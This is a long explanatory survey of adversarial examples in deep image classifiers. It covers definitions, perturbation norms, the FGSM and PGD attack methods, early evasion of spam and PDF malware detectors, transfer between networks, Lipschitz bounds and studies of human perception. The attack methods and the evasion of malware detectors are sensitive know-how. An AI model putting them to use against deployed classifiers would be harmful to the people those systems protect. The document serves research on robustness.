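# Evidence for and against the reality and robustness of adversarial examples in deep networks

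## What is an adversarial example, and what would show that it is real?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although its correct label has not changed. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it as something else after an attacker adds a faint, computed pattern. A person sees the same panda in both versions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they reported them for networks that recognise digits and objects.

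Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons for doing this research: to defend a system against real attackers, to find out how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and to measure how far machine perception is from human perception.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

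A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. Programs often scale each entry to between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for every possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. In a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determines the scores for a given image.

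The loss, written L(x, y), measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

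An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image instead. The input gradient, ∇L(x, y), has one entry for each pixel value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients during training, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network.

### The definition

Take an image x with correct label y, a classifier f that labels it correctly, and a perturbation r, a list of numbers as long as x. Then x + r is an adversarial example for f if

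1. ‖r‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the perturbation, by a stated norm, stays within the perturbation budget ε;
2. f(x + r) ≠ y, meaning that the prediction is now wrong;
3. the correct label of x + r is still y.

The altered image must also be a valid one, with every value between 0 and 1.

Published definitions differ over what counts as a changed prediction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires, as above, that the network label the original image correctly. The formula in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) requires only a wrong prediction on x + r, so an image that the network already got wrong qualifies with no perturbation at all. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) requires the new prediction to differ from the network's original one, which, read literally, includes a perturbation that corrects a mistake. If a network is right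 on 80% of unaltered images, the formula in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* counts the other 20% as adversarial examples before any attack. Such existing errors also lower robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, so a reader needs the accuracy on unaltered images beside it.

No program checks that the correct label has stayed the same. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the definition assumes a small change, under the chosen measure, does not alter the true class. This assumption can hold exactly in artificial problems. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), the label depends on the input along one known direction, so any perturbation at right angles to that direction leaves the label unchanged. Nobody has a formula like this for labelling photographs of dogs, and whether people see no difference has to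 be tested by experiment.

There are also two ways to search for an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Because the exact minimum is hard to find, they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. Most later work fixes a size limit ε in advance and asks whether any perturbation within it succeeds. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), on a network for medical scans, still defines the adversarial example by the minimal perturbation and describes the fixed bound as the practical substitute. With a perfect attack, the two approaches would agree, because robust accuracy at ε would be the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Real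 attacks are imperfect, so they overestimate both robust accuracy and the size of the smallest successful perturbation.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A norm turns the list r into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Root-mean-square distortion, which Szegedy and colleagues reported, is the L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of values, so it gives a typical change per value.

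An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value in an image to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value in a 224×224×3 image changes by the full amount, the L2 norm of the change is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. The root-mean-square distortion is also 0.031, because every value changes by the same amount.

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | Root mean square |
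|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of a 224×224×3 image moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| A 7×7 patch of the same image goes from black to white | 1 | 12.1 | 0.031 |
| One value of the same image moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.00008 |
| Every value of a 28×28 grey image moves by 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 0.25 |

A white patch seven pixels wide has almost the same L2 length as a faint change spread over the whole picture, though a person would spot the patch at once. L2 lengths also can't be compared across image sizes. The change to the small grey image in the last row, which has the format of the handwritten-digit collection MNIST, has a shorter L2 length than the change spread over the whole larger image, even though it moves each pixel eight times as far. Units also differ between papers, since some count pixel values from 0 to 255 and write ε = 8 where others write 8/255.

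Perturbation limits of this kind describe real attackers poorly, since someone trying to fool a camera doesn't have to stay within an L∞ bound. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the norms as well-defined test conditions. They argue that a network that fails against small-norm perturbations will almost certainly fail in realistic settings too, although passing the small-norm test does not guarantee robustness there.

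### How an attack finds the perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker runs the network on x, computes the input gradient by backpropagation, and keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker then moves every pixel value by ε, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative, and resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it. The sign is enough because, for a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change to that pixel. Under an L∞ budget, each term in the sum is largest when the pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry, however small that entry is. This attack is the best possible one against a linear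 classifier that separates two classes, but it is only an approximation for a deep network because the gradient changes as the pixels move.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted range. Under an L∞ budget, projection clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original back to that limit. Under an L2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used a version that starts from the original image and moves each pixel one brightness step at a time, for ten rounds when the budget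 is 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the search from random starting points inside the budget. The final losses from 100,000 starts around each of several test images clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Neither method guarantees a wrong prediction. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce an "adversarial image", whether or not the network misclassifies it, so some of their adversarial images are not adversarial examples as defined above.

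### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t. To make a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with t in the loss and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t. The distinction matters most when a classifier has many similar labels. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has a thousand categories, an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore also targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which gives errors such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

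Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the network, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the network but may be able to send it images and read its outputs. A score-based attack uses the full list of scores, while a decision-based attack uses only the winning label. Even a black-box attacker usually knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that someone attacking an image classifier at least knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what kinds of pictures the network was trained on.

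An attacker without access to the target network can also build an example on another network, the source, and try it on the target. The example transfers if it fools the target. The fooling rate is the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the target.

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, means training a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

### Evading classifiers before 2013

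Researchers were searching for minimum-cost changes that defeat a classifier before the deep-network literature began. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer computes a "minimum cost camouflage" for each message. When the spammer could add up to twenty words per message, a standard filter went from missing 94 of 481 spam messages to missing all 481, while a filter built to anticipate the attack missed 93. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, removed the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker could only send messages and see which ones the filter blocked. In the runs where its search got started, it needed to change a median of 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the word list. By 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at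 test time* (posted online in 2017), were attacking small neural networks and other classifiers by following gradients and projecting back into a permitted distance, much as PGD does. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, write that the earliest work had not yet adopted the notion of a minimal perturbation. That seems too strong, since both spam papers minimise a cost. The later image results showed that the change could be too small for a person to notice, unlike twenty extra words in an email.

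### Four claims and what would test them

"Adversarial examples are real" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that adversarial examples exist. One case that others can check is enough to establish this. It requires a network, an image that the network labels correctly, and an altered copy within the stated budget that the network labels wrongly, although people give both images the same label. A sceptic could reject a case by showing that the original was ambiguous, that the alteration changed what the picture shows, or that the altered file was not a valid image. To reject the claim altogether, a sceptic would have to show that every reported case fails for reasons like these.

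Prevalence is the claim that adversarial examples lie near almost every input. Hand-picked examples cannot support it. Testing it requires drawing images at random, attacking all of them at a fixed budget and reporting the share of attacks that succeed, with random noise of the same size as a control. If noise worked as well as the attack, the result would show only that the network is fragile in general. If noise has no effect, that does not count against prevalence, which concerns how many images have an adversarial example nearby, not how much of the surrounding space such examples fill. Random trials can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, for which a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

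A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists near that image, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. The best-known cause of such misleading failures is gradient masking, a property of a network that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Strong evidence that adversarial examples are not prevalent would be a proof, for most images in a random sample, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The next best evidence would be the sustained failure of adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested.

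Another claim is that adversarial examples transfer to other networks and survive printing, photographing or compression. The fooling rate tests transfer only when compared with a baseline, because the target network also makes mistakes without an attack. A fair comparison uses images that the target labels correctly and adds noise of equal size to the same images. A high fooling rate between networks with different designs and separate training data is stronger evidence of transfer than a high rate between near-copies. To measure persistence, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate as the share of altered images that fooled the network but are labelled correctly again after a transformation such as printing and photographing. Fooling rates no higher than those for noise, or destruction rates close to 100%, would count against the claim. They would also make the examples less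 dangerous in practice, but a white-box attack on the original file would still work.

The last claim is that a particular theory explains adversarial examples. Their existence alone cannot decide between theories, since every theory is meant to explain it. A theory gains support when it predicts something its rivals do not, or when removing the proposed cause removes the examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step along the sign of the gradient fooled many networks, and they took this as evidence that the networks behave almost linearly. The result is relevant because a theory of extreme irregularity gives no reason to expect one straight step to work, though it does not rule out every other explanation. Testing whether examples transfer between networks can also help decide between theories. If adversarial examples came only from accidents of one network's training, they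 should rarely fool a second network trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues used this reasoning in 2013 to argue that overfitting to a particular model or training set could not be the whole explanation.

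## What did the first reports find, and how strong was their evidence?

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples while studying what deep networks learn to recognize in images. According to Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the smallest change that would give an image a new label and expected the background or the object's shape to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. Their 2013 report covers three types of system: AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition; a car detector built on QuocNet, a network that learned its features from ten million YouTube images; and a set of small classifiers for MNIST digits.

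### The search for the smallest change

For an image x and a wrong label t, Szegedy and colleagues minimised

c‖r‖ + L(x + r, t), keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation short and making the network confident in the wrong label. They did the minimisation with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from the gradients at its recent steps and keeps each value within set limits. They repeated the run with different values of c, looking for the shortest perturbation that still produced the label t.

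A larger c favours shorter perturbations, so the best choice is the largest c that works. The paper specifies the "minimum c", which is right only if the constant multiplies the loss rather than the perturbation's length, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). The method is exact when the loss is convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss is not convex.

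### Success on every image

Szegedy and colleagues reported that every image they tried, on every network, had an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. They chose the examples shown in the paper at random and made the network classify all of them as "ostrich", so they had not picked easy images or target labels similar to the true ones. If the 64 images were a random sample and every attack on them worked, the success rate on ImageNet photographs in general is very probably above 95%. However, the paper doesn't report how much the distortion varied, so a few images may have needed a much larger change than the average.

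Fooling the digit classifiers took larger changes. The average was 0.058 (15 brightness steps) for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and 0.14 (36 steps) for a linear classifier trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights. The linear classifier was harder to fool but much less accurate, misreading 20% of unaltered test digits.

Complete success would prove little without these distances, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a dog with one of an ostrich. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, also point out that some perturbation will always change the label, so the size needed is what matters. Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full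 range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% still got the right label. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 left none right, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

### Repeats on other networks

Gu and Rigazio, at Panasonic, ran nearly the same search on four MNIST networks. One was convolutional, meaning that it scans small filters across the image, a design Szegedy and colleagues had not tried on digits. The attacks succeeded on 99.6% to 100% of images, but Gu and Rigazio had tuned the search to reach at least 99%, so the informative result is the average distortion, which was 0.084 to 0.098. They define distortion as the mean squared change, without a square root. If that is right, the root-mean-square change would be about 0.3, several times what Szegedy and colleagues found. It is more likely that they left out the root sign by mistake,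 because the printed figures are so close to the earlier ones.

Tabacof and Valle attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network from 2013, using 25 photographs and five target labels for each. The standard deviation of the pixel changes averaged 1.9 brightness steps, close to the 1.7 for AlexNet. It varied widely between examples, with a spread of 2.0 steps, so some examples needed twice the average change. Attacks on their two classifiers of digits needed 18 and 23 steps, within the range Szegedy and colleagues had reported.

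A later test gave less support to the claim of success on every image. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) used the L-BFGS search and a sign-of-gradient attack on AlexNet and two newer ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and VGG. When the perturbations were at most slightly visible, the networks still classified 10% to 20% of images correctly. They concluded that some images have no imperceptible adversarial example. However, their test was harder for the attacker, because an attack counted only if it pushed the correct label out of the network's top five guesses. They also set the threshold of visibility themselves, after looking at a few hundred pictures. A better attack might have fooled the networks on the remaining images.

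Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) wrote in *DeepFool* that no effective method yet existed for accurately measuring robustness on large image collections, and they introduced an attack that outperformed existing ones. The distances found by earlier attacks are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed to fool a network. Independent groups had confirmed that adversarial examples exist and that tiny changes are often enough to make a network misclassify ImageNet photographs, but they had not shown that every image has an imperceptible adversarial example.

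### Did the examples fool other networks?

To test whether adversarial examples transfer across training sets, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They altered test digits to fool each network, then ran all three networks on the altered digits.

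| Test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered for A, smallest distortion (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered for B, smallest distortion (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered for C, smallest distortion (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
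| Altered for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion, adversarial examples fooled networks trained on the other half of the training data 5.1% to 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for noise, a difference of only three to six mistakes per hundred digits. The paper gives no error bars. Szegedy and colleagues write that they altered the test set, which holds 10,000 digits, but all six of these transfer rates correspond to whole numbers of digits out of 256. If 256 was the real sample size, 5.1% is 13 digits, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 8.5%, with the low end barely above the rate for noise.

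Low transfer at this size isn't surprising. The search stops as soon as an image crosses the source network's decision boundary, the dividing line between two labels. If another network's boundary lies even slightly further out, that network still labels the digit correctly. Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 raised the error rates between networks trained on different halves to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. This is much stronger evidence that the examples weren't just accidents of one training set. The training set still mattered a great deal. A and B were trained on the same half, and examples made for one fooled the other 96% to 98% of the time.

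The description of this enlargement contains two slips. The text says that going from 0.06 to 0.1 magnifies the distortion by 40%, but the increase is about 67%. The printed formula is

x + 0.1 · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x′ is the adversarial example. With the ordinary L2 norm, the new perturbation would have a total length of 0.1. Spread over 784 pixels, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.1/28, or about 0.004, so the formula would shrink the perturbation to a seventeenth of its size. It gives the stated 0.1 only if the norm means the root-mean-square value.

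Szegedy and colleagues also compared six classifiers trained on the same digits. Among the three with hidden layers, examples made for one network fooled another 2% to 20% of the time, while noise of 0.1 caused errors less than 1% of the time. The heavily penalised linear classifier misread 21% to 25% of the digits altered for those three networks, but this doesn't show transfer, because it had also misread 21% of the unaltered training digits. Examples made for that classifier transferred best, at 34% to 76%, but they also had the largest changes.

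All these figures come from small, non-convolutional digit classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues gave no such figures for ImageNet, where Luo and colleagues later found weaker transfer. In the worst case, networks correctly classified 40% to 60% of images with perturbations that were made for a different network and were at most slightly visible. Later studies of transfer used many more networks and stronger attacks.

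### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for how a network can classify new images well yet fail on so many images close to them. They suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so they almost never appear in a test set, but are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so they lie near virtually every test image. They described these examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit, and said that they did not have a deep understanding of how often such examples occur.

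The comparison with rational numbers can't be exact. Every interval on the number line contains a rational number, yet the rationals have a total length of zero. In an ordinary neural network, a small enough change to the input changes the scores only slightly, so if a wrong label scores higher than all others at one point, it also does so throughout a small ball around that point. Adversarial regions therefore have some volume, but how much was still unknown.

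Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images and checked whether the wrong label survived. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to move an image out of the adversarial region, especially on ImageNet. Gu and Rigazio first thought the blind spots were small and local, but they gave up that idea when noise failed to restore most of the correct labels. Both results are evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points or confined to very thin pockets. However, random noise explores typical directions, so a region could withstand the noise and still be narrow in a few particular directions. Tabacof and Valle also found that the original images kept their labels under noise even more reliably than the adversarial images did so, as Szegedy and colleagues had supposed, random changes to a photograph seldom produce an adversarial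 example.

Goodfellow, an author of the 2013 paper, later called the small pockets a myth. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, he argued that most arbitrary points in the input space get a wrong label, and described a network that confidently labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses. This result doesn't refute the pocket hypothesis, because random noise is far from any photograph and the hypothesis concerns the space immediately around real images. Separately, Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial examples to occupy broad regions because they theorized that networks behave almost linearly.

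Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how many images have an adversarial example within a given distance. A one-step attack that moved each pixel by 0.2 of a brightness step cut accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points on every ImageNet network they tested. For smaller changes, the loss was roughly proportional to the size of the change, with no sign of a distance below which failures stopped. Most images resisted the 0.2-step attack, so the distance to the nearest failure varies widely between images.

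*Multi-attacks* (2023), a more recent paper, suggests that the regions are also extremely numerous. Adding a single perturbation to more than 100 different photographs made an ImageNet classifier give each one a separately chosen wrong label. With 1,000 labels, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, ways to assign labels to 100 images. The paper uses this number to estimate how many distinct high-confidence regions surround every image, but the estimate depends on a simple model because so many regions can't be counted directly.

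### What the Lipschitz bounds allow

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for instability in AlexNet's weights. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. For each layer, they used the largest factor by which the weights can stretch any input as an upper bound on this constant. The operations between layers do not stretch distances, so multiplying the layer bounds gives a bound for the whole network. The layer bounds ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000.

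A small Lipschitz constant L would guarantee robustness to small perturbations. A perturbation r can change the gap between two scores by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖, so if the winning label's score leads every other score by m, the label cannot change while ‖r‖ is below m/(√2 × L). With a lead of 10 and L at 790,000, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of 0.000009, far less than one brightness step in a single pixel. A longer perturbation would not necessarily succeed, and Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds allow for adversarial examples but do not prove that any exist.

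Later work found that such products can be far too large. Multiplying the worst cases assumes that the direction one layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. The paper also tests a ten-layer network with only two inputs, small enough for a fine grid search. The product of the layer bounds was 19,248, but the steepest slope the search found was 17.1.

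A speaker at a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, whose slides later appeared as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, found the Lipschitz argument unpersuasive because the constant describes the whole input space, while adversarial examples concern the neighbourhood of particular images. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports local measurements. For the convolutional layers of one copy of AlexNet, the product of the layer bounds was 2,510, but the steepest slope at any of 500 photographs was 1.44. Across a million random pairs of different photographs, the largest ratio of output change to input change was only 0.0073. Relative to the size of the change, a small alteration to a photograph can therefore change the network's features about 200 times as much as swapping it for another photograph, which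 is better evidence of instability than the product of the layer bounds. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, later used tighter local bounds to guarantee a minimum size for adversarial perturbations on AlexNet and VGG-16.

### Attacks on malware detectors in the same year

Biggio and colleagues also published their gradient attack in 2013, but to study how an attacker might evade a security system. In a small demonstration, they trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, on 100 images of threes and sevens, then altered a three until the machine classified it as a seven. The attacker could change the image by a total of 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six per pixel, and the changes were clearly visible. The digit classifier was linear, although Biggio and Roli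 later described the altered digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. The 2013 paper's nonlinear classifiers appeared in its main experiment, on PDF files.

That experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The classifiers counted how often certain keywords occurred, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. The harmful content stayed in the file, so the correct label was still "malicious". Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

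Biggio and colleagues concluded that neural networks had at first seemed much more robust because the attack stalled after a few steps in flat regions of the networks' output, where the gradient was close to zero. This was an early case of gradient masking. When they added a term to the attack's objective that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, the attack worked far more often.

Biggio and colleagues also attacked classifiers whose parameters they did not know. They trained a substitute on only 100 files, using the target's answers as labels, and attacks built on it worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge. They averaged over five splits of the data and showed error bars, so these results are statistically firmer than the MNIST transfer rates of Szegedy and colleagues. But the task was easier, because the substitute was the same type of classifier as the target and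 had learned to copy its answers.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) described a different failure, producing images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with near certainty. Goodfellow calls such inputs "rubbish class examples" because they belong to no class. They aren't adversarial examples as defined here, since there is no original image and no correct label for the alteration to preserve. They show that a network can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, but they don't show how it behaves on inputs close to a real photograph.

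Nguyen and colleagues produced the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps whichever image gives the highest score for each label. When they changed pixels one by one, the results looked like static. The digit network gave such images a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 labels had an image that scored 99% or more. Images built from regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many contained a feature of the target, such as red stitching for a baseball, and a few looked like the object once a viewer knew the label.

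Some of the images also received the same label from a network they were not evolved for. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave matching labels to 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet and 20.7% of those evolved for GoogLeNet. Chance agreement among 1,000 labels would be far lower.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried retraining the networks with the fooling images labelled as a separate class. After 15 rounds of retraining on digits, the evolutionary algorithm could still produce new images that scored 99.99% confidence, but on ImageNet a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same drawing method into the fooling class, so it had largely learned to detect the style of the images.

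## Would a person see no difference?

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, and for photographs only people can check this. An image still meets the definition if people notice the change, or if it sways a hurried judgement, as long as people with time to look would give it the same label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, stress that the perturbation does not have to be invisible. They judge both people and networks against the label that people gave the unaltered image.

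Very small perturbations are nearly invisible. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, showed 50 online participants two images in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second, and asked whether they were identical. For perturbations with an L2 length of 1, or about two-thirds of a brightness step per pixel value, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 97.4% when the two images were different photographs, so they were paying attention. They might have noticed more of the perturbations if they had seen the images for longer.

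### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool many networks also affect people. They computed each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, four times the common limit of 8 and enough for people to notice. In some sessions, participants saw a picture of a cat or dog for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing, and then pressed a button for "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

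The 38 participants made more mistakes when the perturbation pointed towards the wrong answer than when the experimenters flipped the same perturbation upside down. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse; with spiders and snakes, 16 of 24; with vegetables, 23 of 32. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same group sizes, apparently the same data, and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect on networks was far larger. The upright perturbations fooled two networks that weren't used to make them 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the networks' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images.

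A flipped perturbation is as strong as the original but covers different parts of the picture, so the upright version might have hidden the cat's ears. Another condition is less open to this objection. Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of 40 steps that pointed towards either "cat" or "dog", and participants had to choose between those two. They picked the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat. The preference was clear when people answered quickly but not statistically significant when they answered slowly.

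Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class, but their evidence was thin. They invited readers to look at the pictures and surveyed 13 people by email about one image of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task without a time limit on about 50 people, who made errors on 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. So even at 32 steps, people still classify most images correctly, though the perturbation makes some harder to recognize.

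### Small perturbations and unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness steps and left the images on the screen until the participant answered. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The team ran three versions of this test, each with nearly 400 people.

In one version, the photograph showed a cat, and the perturbations made one copy more cat-like to the networks and the other less. People might have chosen the first copy just because it looked sharper. Another version used a photograph of something else, pushed one copy towards "cat", and gave the other copy the same perturbation mirrored left to right. Here people might have responded to how distorted each copy looked, although a control experiment counted against this. The remaining version pushed the two copies towards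 different wrong classes and alternated the question between those classes. People gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question, which neither sharpness nor distortion can explain. The weakness of this version is that the question is odd, and people asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret it in many ways.

Averaged over the budgets, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, a statistically solid but very small bias. At 2 brightness steps, in the test with two wrong classes, people chose that copy 52% of the time, and a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If a perturbation either settles a choice or leaves it to a coin toss, the perturbations settled about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

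Both copies show the same omelette, so neither answer in this task is a mistake. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The study therefore supports the assumption that such perturbations leave the label unchanged, but refutes the common belief that they have no effect on people.

The bias also depends on the network used to make the perturbation. In another experiment, people preferred images made with a self-attention network, which relates every part of an image to every other part, over images made with a convolutional one. Their preference was 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, so sensitivity to contours may be part of what people and networks share.

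### Can people guess the network's answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked instead whether people can work out which label a network gave an image. They told participants that a machine had named each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to choose its answer from a list. They recruited 1,800 people across eight experiments. Five experiments used the unrecognisable images of Nguyen and colleagues, which have no correct label. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a visible patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered textures.

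Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average.

| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognisable patterns | Network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
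| The same patterns | Network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static | 8 images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label and a random one | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Network's label and a random one | 60% | 50% |

In Zhou and Firestone's experiments with 48 labels, 88% to 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. But a person only had to choose the network's label for 2 of the 48 images to be counted, and 45% of people would have done that by guessing at random. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half of the images.

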